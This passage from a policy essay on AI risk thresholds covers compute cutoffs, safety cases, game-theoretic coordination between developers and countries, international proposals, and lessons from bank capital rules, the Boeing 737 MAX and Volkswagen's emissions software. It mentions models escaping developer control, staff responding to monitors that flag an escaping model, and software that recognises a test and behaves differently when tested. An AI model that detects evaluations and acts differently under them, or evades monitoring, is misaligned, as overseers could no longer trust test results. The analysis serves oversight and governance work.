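In the European debate, both governments and experts supported changing the compute threshold. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported revising it, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports advice to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. California's AB 1 would lower that state's threshold from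 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, roughly the current EU figure.

Epoch AI's list gives an idea of what the European increase would have done in mid-2025. It has numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and of these, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. The other 23 would have lost their automatic classification, including both listed models from the French company Mistral. The increase is a correction if the threshold is meant to find the most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, but a weakening if it is meant to cover every model with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023, unless experience with those models has shown the worry to be mistaken.

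Anyone who proposes changing a threshold can show the effect by applying the old and new versions to the same models and publishing which models change category. Anthropic could have done this in February 2026, when it replaced a research threshold that its models were approaching. It could also have kept the old threshold for the next release and applied the new one only afterwards, so that no model then in development benefited. An outside reviewer could check the comparison. None of this requires a regulator, but a developer with a nearly finished model has little reason to do it voluntarily.

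Governments have conflicts of interest too, as the French and German position suggests. Their advantage is that a delegated act or a bill leaves a public record, and other institutions can block it. The advantage disappears when the process is secret, as it is for the National Security Agency's cyber threshold.

### Safety cases

A safety case, the developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough, can keep a requirement constant while the tests change. In the biological weapon example, the main claim might be that releasing the model adds no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. To support that claim, the developer might argue that the model can't double a novice's success rate, that filters stop nine out of ten dangerous requests, and that no one can steal the weights and remove the filters.

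If the next model can double the success rate, the first supporting claim fails. The developer can then rely more on the filters if it shows that they still work against a more capable model. It can also replace a saturated quiz with a laboratory trial, or add evidence about the computing used when the model runs, which no training threshold would cover. The main claim stays the same. A safety case also changes the default, because the model can't go ahead until the developer has made a convincing argument, whereas under a fixed test it can go ahead if nobody finds a problem.

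This flexibility makes safety cases harder to judge. Two developers may defend similar models with different arguments, and a skilled writer can make a weak argument look thorough. Every case also depends on assumptions. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77 per cent. A single false assumption was enough to cause OpenAI's September breach, though having written it down helped the company identify what had gone wrong.

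A reviewer also needs to see the choices behind the evidence. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. In the example above, the developer would have to state that it stopped after 100 failed attempts and explain why it thought that was enough. If it had stopped after 1,000 for its previous model, the regulator could ask what had changed.

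Safety cases still need thresholds. Somebody must decide which models require a case and how much risk its main claim may allow. A compute threshold is adequate for the first decision. Somebody must also be able to reject the case, and at present that is usually a body inside the company. A government reviewer would be more independent, but would need enough expertise to challenge an argument written by the people who know the model best, and enough staff to do so for every new generation.

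## Coordination between companies and between countries

A well-chosen threshold can still fail if a developer that follows it loses business to one that doesn't. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause, and President Trump made a similar argument about China when he rejected a longer review of new models. The strength of the argument depends on what each side would do if it were sure the other would accept the same limits, as a simple model from game theory shows.

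### Two developers and one threshold

Suppose two developers have each promised to hold back any model that crosses a certain capability threshold. Each now has such a model and must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the threshold or relax it. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them on an arbitrary scale, with developer A's score first.

| | B keeps the threshold | B relaxes it |
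|---|---|---|
| A keeps the threshold | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A relaxes it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer that relaxes its thresholds alone takes its rival's customers. If both relax theirs, neither gains an advantage, and both have a more dangerous product on the market.

If developer B keeps the threshold, developer A gets 4 by relaxing it and 3 by keeping it. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by keeping it. Relaxing is one point better either way, so A relaxes whatever B has promised. The same holds for B, so both relax and get 2 each, when they could both have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

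A penalty of more than one point for relaxing the threshold makes keeping it the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. If a regulator takes 1.5 points from any developer that relaxes, A gets 2.5 instead of 3 by relaxing when B keeps the threshold, and 0.5 instead of 1 when B relaxes. Both developers then keep the threshold, so each gets 3. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that restricts it, as long as the rule also restricts its rival. If only A faced the penalty, A would keep the threshold, B would relax, and A would get 1, which is worse than having no rule. The penalty must also be larger if the regulator misses some breaches, and has to be more than five points if it catches only one in five.

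Now suppose that relaxing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because customers would distrust the product or the developer's own staff would resign. Each developer then prefers to keep the threshold if the other does, since that is worth 3, but still prefers to relax if the other relaxes. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one in which both keep the threshold and one in which both relax.

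In an assurance game, the developers lack confidence in each other. With these numbers, A should keep the threshold if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A shared rule can provide that confidence even with a weak penalty. A fine of half a point, which would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, lowers the required confidence to one-third. A trusted inspector might provide enough confidence even without the power to impose fines.

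The model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including that developers release models repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals did last time. If one breach ends the cooperation for good, a developer that relaxes the threshold gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a patient company might therefore keep the threshold without a regulator, provided rivals could detect a breach. A company would be less patient if it expected one lead to decide the whole race.

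There are also more than two developers. If A has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to keep the threshold, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent, assuming they decide independently. If a single defector is enough to take A's customers, A needs all five to keep the threshold, and 59 per cent is below the two-thirds chance it needed with one rival.

Finally, the table leaves out the public, so two developers could each get 3 by keeping a threshold that is far too loose. A shared rule can stop companies from undercutting each other, but someone must still choose a good threshold.

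### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both mention their rivals in their policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

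Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Its conditions are better than nothing, especially the public announcement, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Two of them also become easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless. If OpenAI's filters stopped nine in ten dangerous requests and a rival's stopped four in ten, OpenAI could let its own fall to five in ten and still be more protective, although five times as many dangerous requests would get through. It could also argue that this added little overall risk, because attackers could already use the rival's model.

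Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes clauses on when the company will hold back. It attributes the change in the company's approach to a "collective action problem" and says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

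If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

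These are the preferences of a company in an assurance game. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the most worrying situation, in which a competitor is close behind with poor or unknown safeguards. It adds that it might pause anyway, and will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. One secretive competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, objected that the old policy should have stated any dependence on competitors directly.

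A conditional promise is more believable than an unconditional one that a company would abandon under pressure. But when companies' promises depend on each other's conduct, they can support either strict or loose safeguards. OpenAI's clause lets it loosen its safeguards after a rival does, while Anthropic's commits it to matching rivals with strong safeguards. An outside body that checked every developer's safeguards and published the results would help both companies stay at the stricter level, because neither would have to guess what the other was doing.

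### Agreements between companies

Anthropic would like third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is adequate. Until governments arrange this, Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards organisations could make these decisions through voluntary schemes.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September relies partly on mutual oversight. "They're really going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But each company writes its own controls under the accord, so there is no common threshold that one signatory could accuse another of breaking. Trump also said the companies were "at stake" if something went wrong. That is a real penalty, but it comes only after the harm, and only if people can trace the harm to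 the company. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn their steps into law over time.

A stricter agreement would need support from companies that disagree about whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. If only the first group agreed to hold back, Meta would have more to gain from continuing. More companies joined the Seoul commitments, but those let each company set its own thresholds.

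American and European competition law also restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to hold back new models resembles a cartel's agreement to limit supply. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

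Companies face less legal risk when they share test methods or warn each other about incidents, because each remains free to decide what to sell. They can also lobby together for a law that requires the same delay from everyone. Such a law would remove most of the legal risk and provide the penalty that a private agreement lacks.

### A single government project

A government could also end the competition between its own companies by combining their most advanced work in one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the United States might do this safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work.

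The project would set risk thresholds beyond which development had to stop. Its technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. The reporting thresholds would be well below the stopping thresholds, to give leaders some warning. At set checkpoints, the team would have to make a safety case before continuing. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

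One set of stopping points would then cover every American frontier model, and no domestic competitor could benefit from a pause. The government might have to ban large training runs elsewhere to achieve this. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might in effect allow such a ban, but notes that this is contested.

The project would still have foreign rivals, and would probably be created to beat them. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing" to AGI. The officials in charge would be as tempted to relax a threshold as companies are now, perhaps more so. The board is meant to resist that pressure, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to stay willing to give up the race if they can't win it safely. One team would prepare for diplomacy with adversaries, and another would develop ways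 to verify an international agreement. These preparations are necessary because a single national project recreates the two-developer problem between countries.

### Three ways for countries to coordinate

Governments face a version of the problem developer A faced when it alone was subject to a penalty. A country that holds its own companies to a strict threshold may lose business to countries that don't, and its people remain exposed to foreign models. Countries can coordinate in three main ways, which differ in how much control each country gives up.

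An international body could set one threshold for everyone. Alternatively, countries could recognise each other's tests while each decides what result is acceptable. Or they could pass similar laws, as the US states of California, New York and Illinois have done. Each country would then run its own tests and either choose its own thresholds or leave that choice to developers.

Suppose a laboratory in one country finds that novices using a new model succeed at a biological task 1.6 times as often as novices without it.

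| Arrangement | Who sets the cutoff | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| International threshold | The international body | With a common cutoff of 1.5, every country requires stricter safeguards |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Each country | Every country accepts the figure of 1.6. One with a cutoff of 1.5 requires safeguards, and one with a cutoff of 2 does not |
| National laws on a common template | Each country or its developers | Another country may run a different test and get a different figure, then compare it with its own cutoff |

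Mutual recognition saves developers from repeating expensive tests and gives countries without their own laboratories access to good evidence. But recognising another country's test results is safer than recognising its approvals. If every country had to admit any model that one country had approved, developers would seek approval from the most lenient regulator.

A common template is the easiest form of coordination to agree on because no government has to accept another's judgement. It also means companies don't have to write a different document for each country. But two frameworks with the same headings can set different thresholds, such as 1.5 and 3, and the shared format may make them look equally strict.

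The foundations for mutual recognition already exist. In 2024 several governments formed a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU's AI Office among the network's founders. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As its new name suggests, the network works to improve tests, and it has no power to set a threshold or stop a release.

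### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public collection of tests.

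Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the decision to them. All the signatories agree to share information about serious incidents. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, leaves the thresholds to each country, because its safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise.

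The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron was citing 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Call as of 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. It also reports that the Call contains no shared risk limits and that the French group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

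The Call is most useful if developers are in an assurance game, because comparable test results and early warnings would let careful companies see that others were being careful too. It would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, because signatories would face no penalty for relaxing their safeguards, and Google and Meta have promised nothing under it.

Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets, which would add a penalty for refusing. The countries that signed could do this without waiting for the United States or China. A foreign developer would have to weigh the cost of the safeguards against the loss of customers in those countries. The threat would work best on companies that sell access to their models, and would do much less about a dangerous model that a company used only internally or one whose weights anyone could download.

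### The UN secretary-general's proposal

At the end of a summit in Barbados two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. He urged countries to develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the main elements, including common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and help for countries that lack the means to apply them.

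The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A common baseline could be an international threshold, or just a list of subjects that every national law should cover. Guterres asked countries to begin discussions, so they still have to decide which it will be, who would set it and what would happen to a country that ignored it.

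In September, Guterres said that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). OpenAI's pause later that month fits his description fairly well. It reduced the danger from OpenAI's own models, but it did not commit other developers to anything, and outsiders had to take the company's word for most of it.

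The best argument for involving the UN is that people everywhere bear the risk. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's July talks on governing AI had never taken part in such a discussion before, allAfrica reports. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She also wants her government to buy a foreign model only if it can cut off access to the model in an emergency. That would protect Barbados from a malfunctioning service it had bought, but not from an attacker abroad using the same model.

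The UN includes almost every country, but only a few have companies that can train a frontier model. A smaller forum might reach an agreement sooner. The United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, whose cooperation matters most.

### China's standards and commitments

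China controls AI releases more than most countries do. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. But the assessments focus heavily on forbidden content, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how much it would help with a biological weapon.

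Chinese organisations have also begun to address the dangers that Western frameworks cover. In December 2024, a group of companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks. It has "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as earlier warnings, much like Google DeepMind's critical levels and alert thresholds. The same year, a government-backed standards committee added loss of control to its safety framework.

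These documents show that Chinese and Western experts worry about some of the same abilities and describe thresholds in similar ways, which would make it easier to agree on a test. The documents are weaker evidence of what Chinese companies do, because the commitments are voluntary and the committee's framework is guidance. The same is true of most Western frameworks, except where governments have made them compulsory.

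### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to detect whether countries are diverting material to weapons. Each country would regulate its own developers, while the agency would help align national rules, check that governments applied them, and spread the benefits of AI. The agency could develop from the network of safety institutes, first running evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centres.

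A second agreement would penalize countries whose regulation the agency had not certified by barring them from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. A few exporting countries could therefore enforce the rule. Losing access would probably hurt a country that depends on imported chips more than relaxing a threshold could help it. The threat is weaker against a country that can make its own chips, as China increasingly can.

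Critics first object that compliance would be hard to verify, because an AI model is only a file, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs buildings that are hard to hide. Belfield replies that training a frontier model also requires huge, visible buildings. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which might be possible by 2030, could require five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

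Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run, and the inspectors would learn nothing else about what it was running. If 2 per cent of a country's chips were secretly in use, 200 random challenges would reach at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. This works only for chips the inspectors know about, so Belfield would start with a registry that gave each advanced chip its own number.

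These methods can reveal that somebody is training a large model, but not whether its filters work or its developer chose a sensible test cutoff. They also depend on dangerous models still needing enormous computing power, although the amount needed for a given ability is falling quickly. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Chip inspections would therefore be most useful for finding new frontier models early, while governments prepare for smaller developers to match them.

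### Whether countries could agree, and on what

Rivalry between the United States and China is probably the greatest obstacle to coordination between countries. If each government thinks it would gain by relaxing its thresholds whatever the other does, better tests won't change its mind. But that incentive may differ from one danger to another. An engineered disease could spread from either country to the other, and neither would benefit from a model that escaped its developer's control, so each has reason to keep thresholds for those dangers if it can be confident that the other will. Agreeing on a threshold for cyberattack capability is harder because both countries' armed forces want that capability. The US benchmark for it is classified, so it could hardly serve as a shared test.

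International agreement is also slow. Countries took decades to build the nuclear regime, and Belfield expects the AI institutions to take years or decades. Guterres's one-year target is far more ambitious, but he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Developers will release several more generations of models in the meantime.

Governments can shorten the delay by starting with the parts that need the least agreement, such as common test methods and warnings about incidents. A later treaty could contain only the lasting duties and let a technical committee change the thresholds. This would give the committee real power, so countries would probably insist on a right to object, like the one EU member states have when the Commission changes the EU's compute threshold.

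Critics also fear that countries will agree only on the weakest standard. Suppose three countries prefer cutoffs of 1.5, 2 and 3 times the unaided success rate. If all three must consent, the common cutoff will probably be 3. That is an improvement if the third country had no cutoff before, but it makes people less safe if the other two loosen theirs to match. In its policy, Anthropic urges countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom, but careless harmonisation could also lower standards.

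An agreement can reduce this danger by setting a minimum standard and letting countries adopt stricter cutoffs, as the leading US bills would let states do. Developers in the stricter countries would complain that foreign competitors had an advantage, and those countries' governments might gradually give in. A strict country with a large market can address that complaint by applying its own cutoff to every developer that wants to sell there.

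## What banking, aviation and car emissions show

Most of the AI arrangements described so far are too new for anyone to have measured their results. Regulators of banks, aircraft and cars faced the same choice earlier, and each divided the work differently. Bank regulators fixed the formula for capital requirements but let large banks supply the risk estimates. Aviation regulators wrote the standards and let manufacturers' employees certify that aircraft met them. Car regulators set both the emissions limit and the test.

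### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank funds its loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital a bank needs. Its first rules, from 1988, sorted loans into a few classes with fixed risk weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 per cent, and banks needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount, so €100 million of these loans required €8 million of capital. The requirement was the same whether the company was financially sound or not, which gave banks a reason to lend to riskier companies at higher interest rates.

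The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A model estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and the regulators' formula turned that probability into a risk weight. At a probability of 0.38 per cent, €100 million of unsecured loans needed only about €5.2 million in capital, and at 0.54 per cent about €6.1 million. Supervisors had to approve each model, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Even with these checks, the arrangement was close to an AI rule under which the government sets the risk limit and the developer supplies the estimates.

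Regulators can check such estimates by asking many banks to rate the same borrowers. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banking groups rated a common set of governments, banks and big companies. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. The Committee then calculated how far these differences could move a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, from a benchmark of 10 per cent. The effect was less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks and as much as two points for the most extreme, so a bank's way of measuring risk could raise or lower its reported ratio by a fifth.

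The Committee also analysed about 100 banks' actual assets and found that up to three quarters of the variation in their risk weights reflected differences in what they owned. It couldn't say which banks' figures in the common exercise were right, because nobody knew the true risk and most borrowers were of a kind that rarely defaults.

An AI regulator could copy the exercise cheaply by giving several developers and its own scientists the same test results for one model and asking each to estimate the added risk. The banks' results suggest that the participants might agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree about whether either exceeds a limit. Even then, a developer whose estimates were always the lowest would have to explain why.

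### The study of German banks

Banks' estimates can differ without any bank being biased. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests for bias using the fact that German banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time. During the changeover, a bank estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but only some of the estimates affected how much capital it needed. Many companies had loans of both kinds from different banks. Since these banks were predicting whether the same company would default within a year, their estimates should have been about equal on average.

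The German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012 provided data on 1,603 banks. The 45 that adopted their own models were the biggest and made about half of the loans. For the same company in the same year, banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29 per cent lower when that estimate determined their required capital. Correcting an error of that size in a typical estimate would have raised the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

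The gap was widest among the loans that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter of loans, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. That quarter contained about 59,500 yearly loan records, so the banks' figures implied about 36 defaults, but there were about 315. If the regulators' formula had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new rules, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part, an increase of 76 per cent.

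Several findings suggest that incentives were responsible. Banks with less spare capital reported lower default probabilities for the same borrower. Banks also charged higher interest, which supervisors did not see, on the loans they had reported as less risky. This suggests the banks knew those loans were riskier than they had reported.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing loans when these came under the new rules, a change supervisors would have noticed. The error was greater for loans they made after the reform, and part of it may have been innocent. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank wins the customer and its estimate enters the register. The same could happen with AI, because if several developers have equally dangerous models, the one with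 the most optimistic risk estimate will tend to release first, even if all of them are honest.

This is strong evidence against letting a firm's own estimate decide how strict its requirements are, even when an official has approved the method, but weaker evidence that officials should do the estimating. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adjusted their lending to exploit whatever those models missed. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They did not weigh the missing capital against the benefits of the extra lending that the reform encouraged.

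### The 72.5 per cent floor

The Basel Committee responded with a compromise between the banks' numbers and its own. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) still lets a bank use approved models for many kinds of loan, but the bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 per cent of what the regulators' standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion, the bank's total must be at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure.

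| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | €100 billion | €100 billion |
| Bank's own models | €60 billion | €80 billion |
| Floor | €72.5 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Amount that counts | €72.5 billion | €80 billion |
| Capital needed at 8 per cent | €5.8 billion | €6.4 billion |

Without the floor, Bank A would need only €4.8 billion. The floor adds €1 billion to that, whether the bank's models are biased or it really has safer customers. Bank B is unaffected, even if its correct figure is €95 billion. The floor therefore limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, without supervisors having to prove the estimate wrong.

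The Basel Committee went further where it thought banks' own models could not work. It banned them for shareholdings and for operational risks such as fines, and restricted them for loans to large companies and other banks. One reason was that nobody can reliably model assets that rarely default.

By October 2025, the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025). The United States may largely abandon the compromise in favour of the regulators' formula. In March 2026, its regulators proposed ending the internal-models approach for banks with at least $700 billion in assets (Orrick, 2026). These banks now calculate their capital requirements in two ways, but under the proposal they would use a single formula, more detailed than the existing standard one (Covington, *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms*,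 2026). The Federal Reserve expected to vote on the final rules in December (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

But a government formula need not be strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the March proposal would raise required capital for the largest banks by 1.6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under a 2023 version. Together with other recent changes, the proposal would lower required capital by 6 per cent.

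A floor could also work for AI. In the earlier example with 50 attempted biological attacks a year, the limit on added risk was 1 in 5,000. Suppose the regulator estimates that the model adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the developer estimates 1 in 10,000. With a floor of 72.5 per cent of the regulator's estimate, the model would count as adding a risk of at least 1 in 1,400 and would fail, however low the developer's estimate was.

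But a floor of 72.5 per cent would be too high for a danger on which honest experts can differ tenfold, because the regulator's guess would decide nearly every case. A floor of one-third would leave more room for a developer with better evidence. The model would then count as adding a risk of 1 in 3,000, which is still over the limit.

AI differs from banking most in its lack of loss records. Behn and colleagues could detect bias because thousands of companies default and a bank learns within a year whether its prediction was right. Suppose a developer reports that its AI model adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, but the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9 per cent if the developer is right and 99 per cent if it is wrong, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the developer's figure is correct. By the Basel Committee's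 reasoning about rare defaults, developers' own risk models are poorly suited to estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The government's risk models would have the same problem, which supports Koessler and colleagues' preference for capability thresholds.

### Boeing employees who certified for the government

In US aviation, the government writes and publishes the safety standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new type of airliner meets them. But the law allows the FAA to delegate much of the checking to qualified private persons, including a manufacturer's own employees. These employees act for the FAA when they approve a test or a design, although the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA chooses how much to delegate and can take work back.

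The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers mainly because it lacks the staff and money to do it all. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft best, and AI developers make the same argument about their models.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading. In a later review, the FAA (2022) listed the safety issues as including the reliance on a single sensor, the software's repeated commands and how far it could move the tail.

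The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) from a panel of its own experts, NASA's and those of other aviation authorities. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of how MCAS, the plane's anti-stall system, worked and "limited involvement" in overseeing it, so it could not properly assess what Boeing proposed. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. An official who read about each part separately could therefore miss what the whole system might do.

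The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the new design, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*. The agency sometimes broke its own rules and used outdated procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019). The panel found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents in this role had perceived such pressure.

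Not every inquiry condemned delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and recommended improving it. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. For the most critical systems, the FAA must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it lets the manufacturer's employees certify compliance. The FAA must also approve the employees who act on its behalf.

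Public standards did not protect passengers when the officials enforcing them did not understand what they were approving. An AI law could fail in the same way if the government set a good test cutoff and then let a developer's staff certify the results. The SAFE AI Act would place government employees inside the company, which is nearly the reverse of what the FAA did. That is more practical for a handful of AI developers than for the whole aircraft industry. But these evaluators would need to see the complete system, including its tools and filters, and be told about late changes. A test of the model alone could miss a danger that arises only when the model has network access.

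AI regulators lack aviation's agreed physical measures. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks or count how often a sensor fails, and people outside the company can repeat the measurement. An approved aircraft design also stays in service for decades, whereas an AI developer may change its model every few months. After an aircraft accident, investigators can recover the flight recorders. Regulators can also ground the fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX for 20 months, but nobody can withdraw every copy of an AI model once its weights are public.

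Aviation is most comparable to AI where it also lacked a good physical measure, as in predicting how pilots would react. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and correct it within seconds, but the crews in the two crashes faced several confusing alarms at once. Assumptions about what a novice will do with a chatbot's advice, or how quickly staff will respond when a monitor flags an escaping model, are also predictions about human behaviour. A regulator that must delegate some checks could still check these assumptions itself.

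### Volkswagen and the fixed test

For cars, the US government set a numerical limit and prescribed the test. A diesel car could emit at most 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A laboratory put the car on rollers and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. This made results comparable between manufacturers and let engineers know exactly what they had to achieve.

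It also let Volkswagen's engineers write software that recognised the test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers follows the prescribed speeds while nobody turns the wheel. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emission controls fully, and on the road it turned them down.

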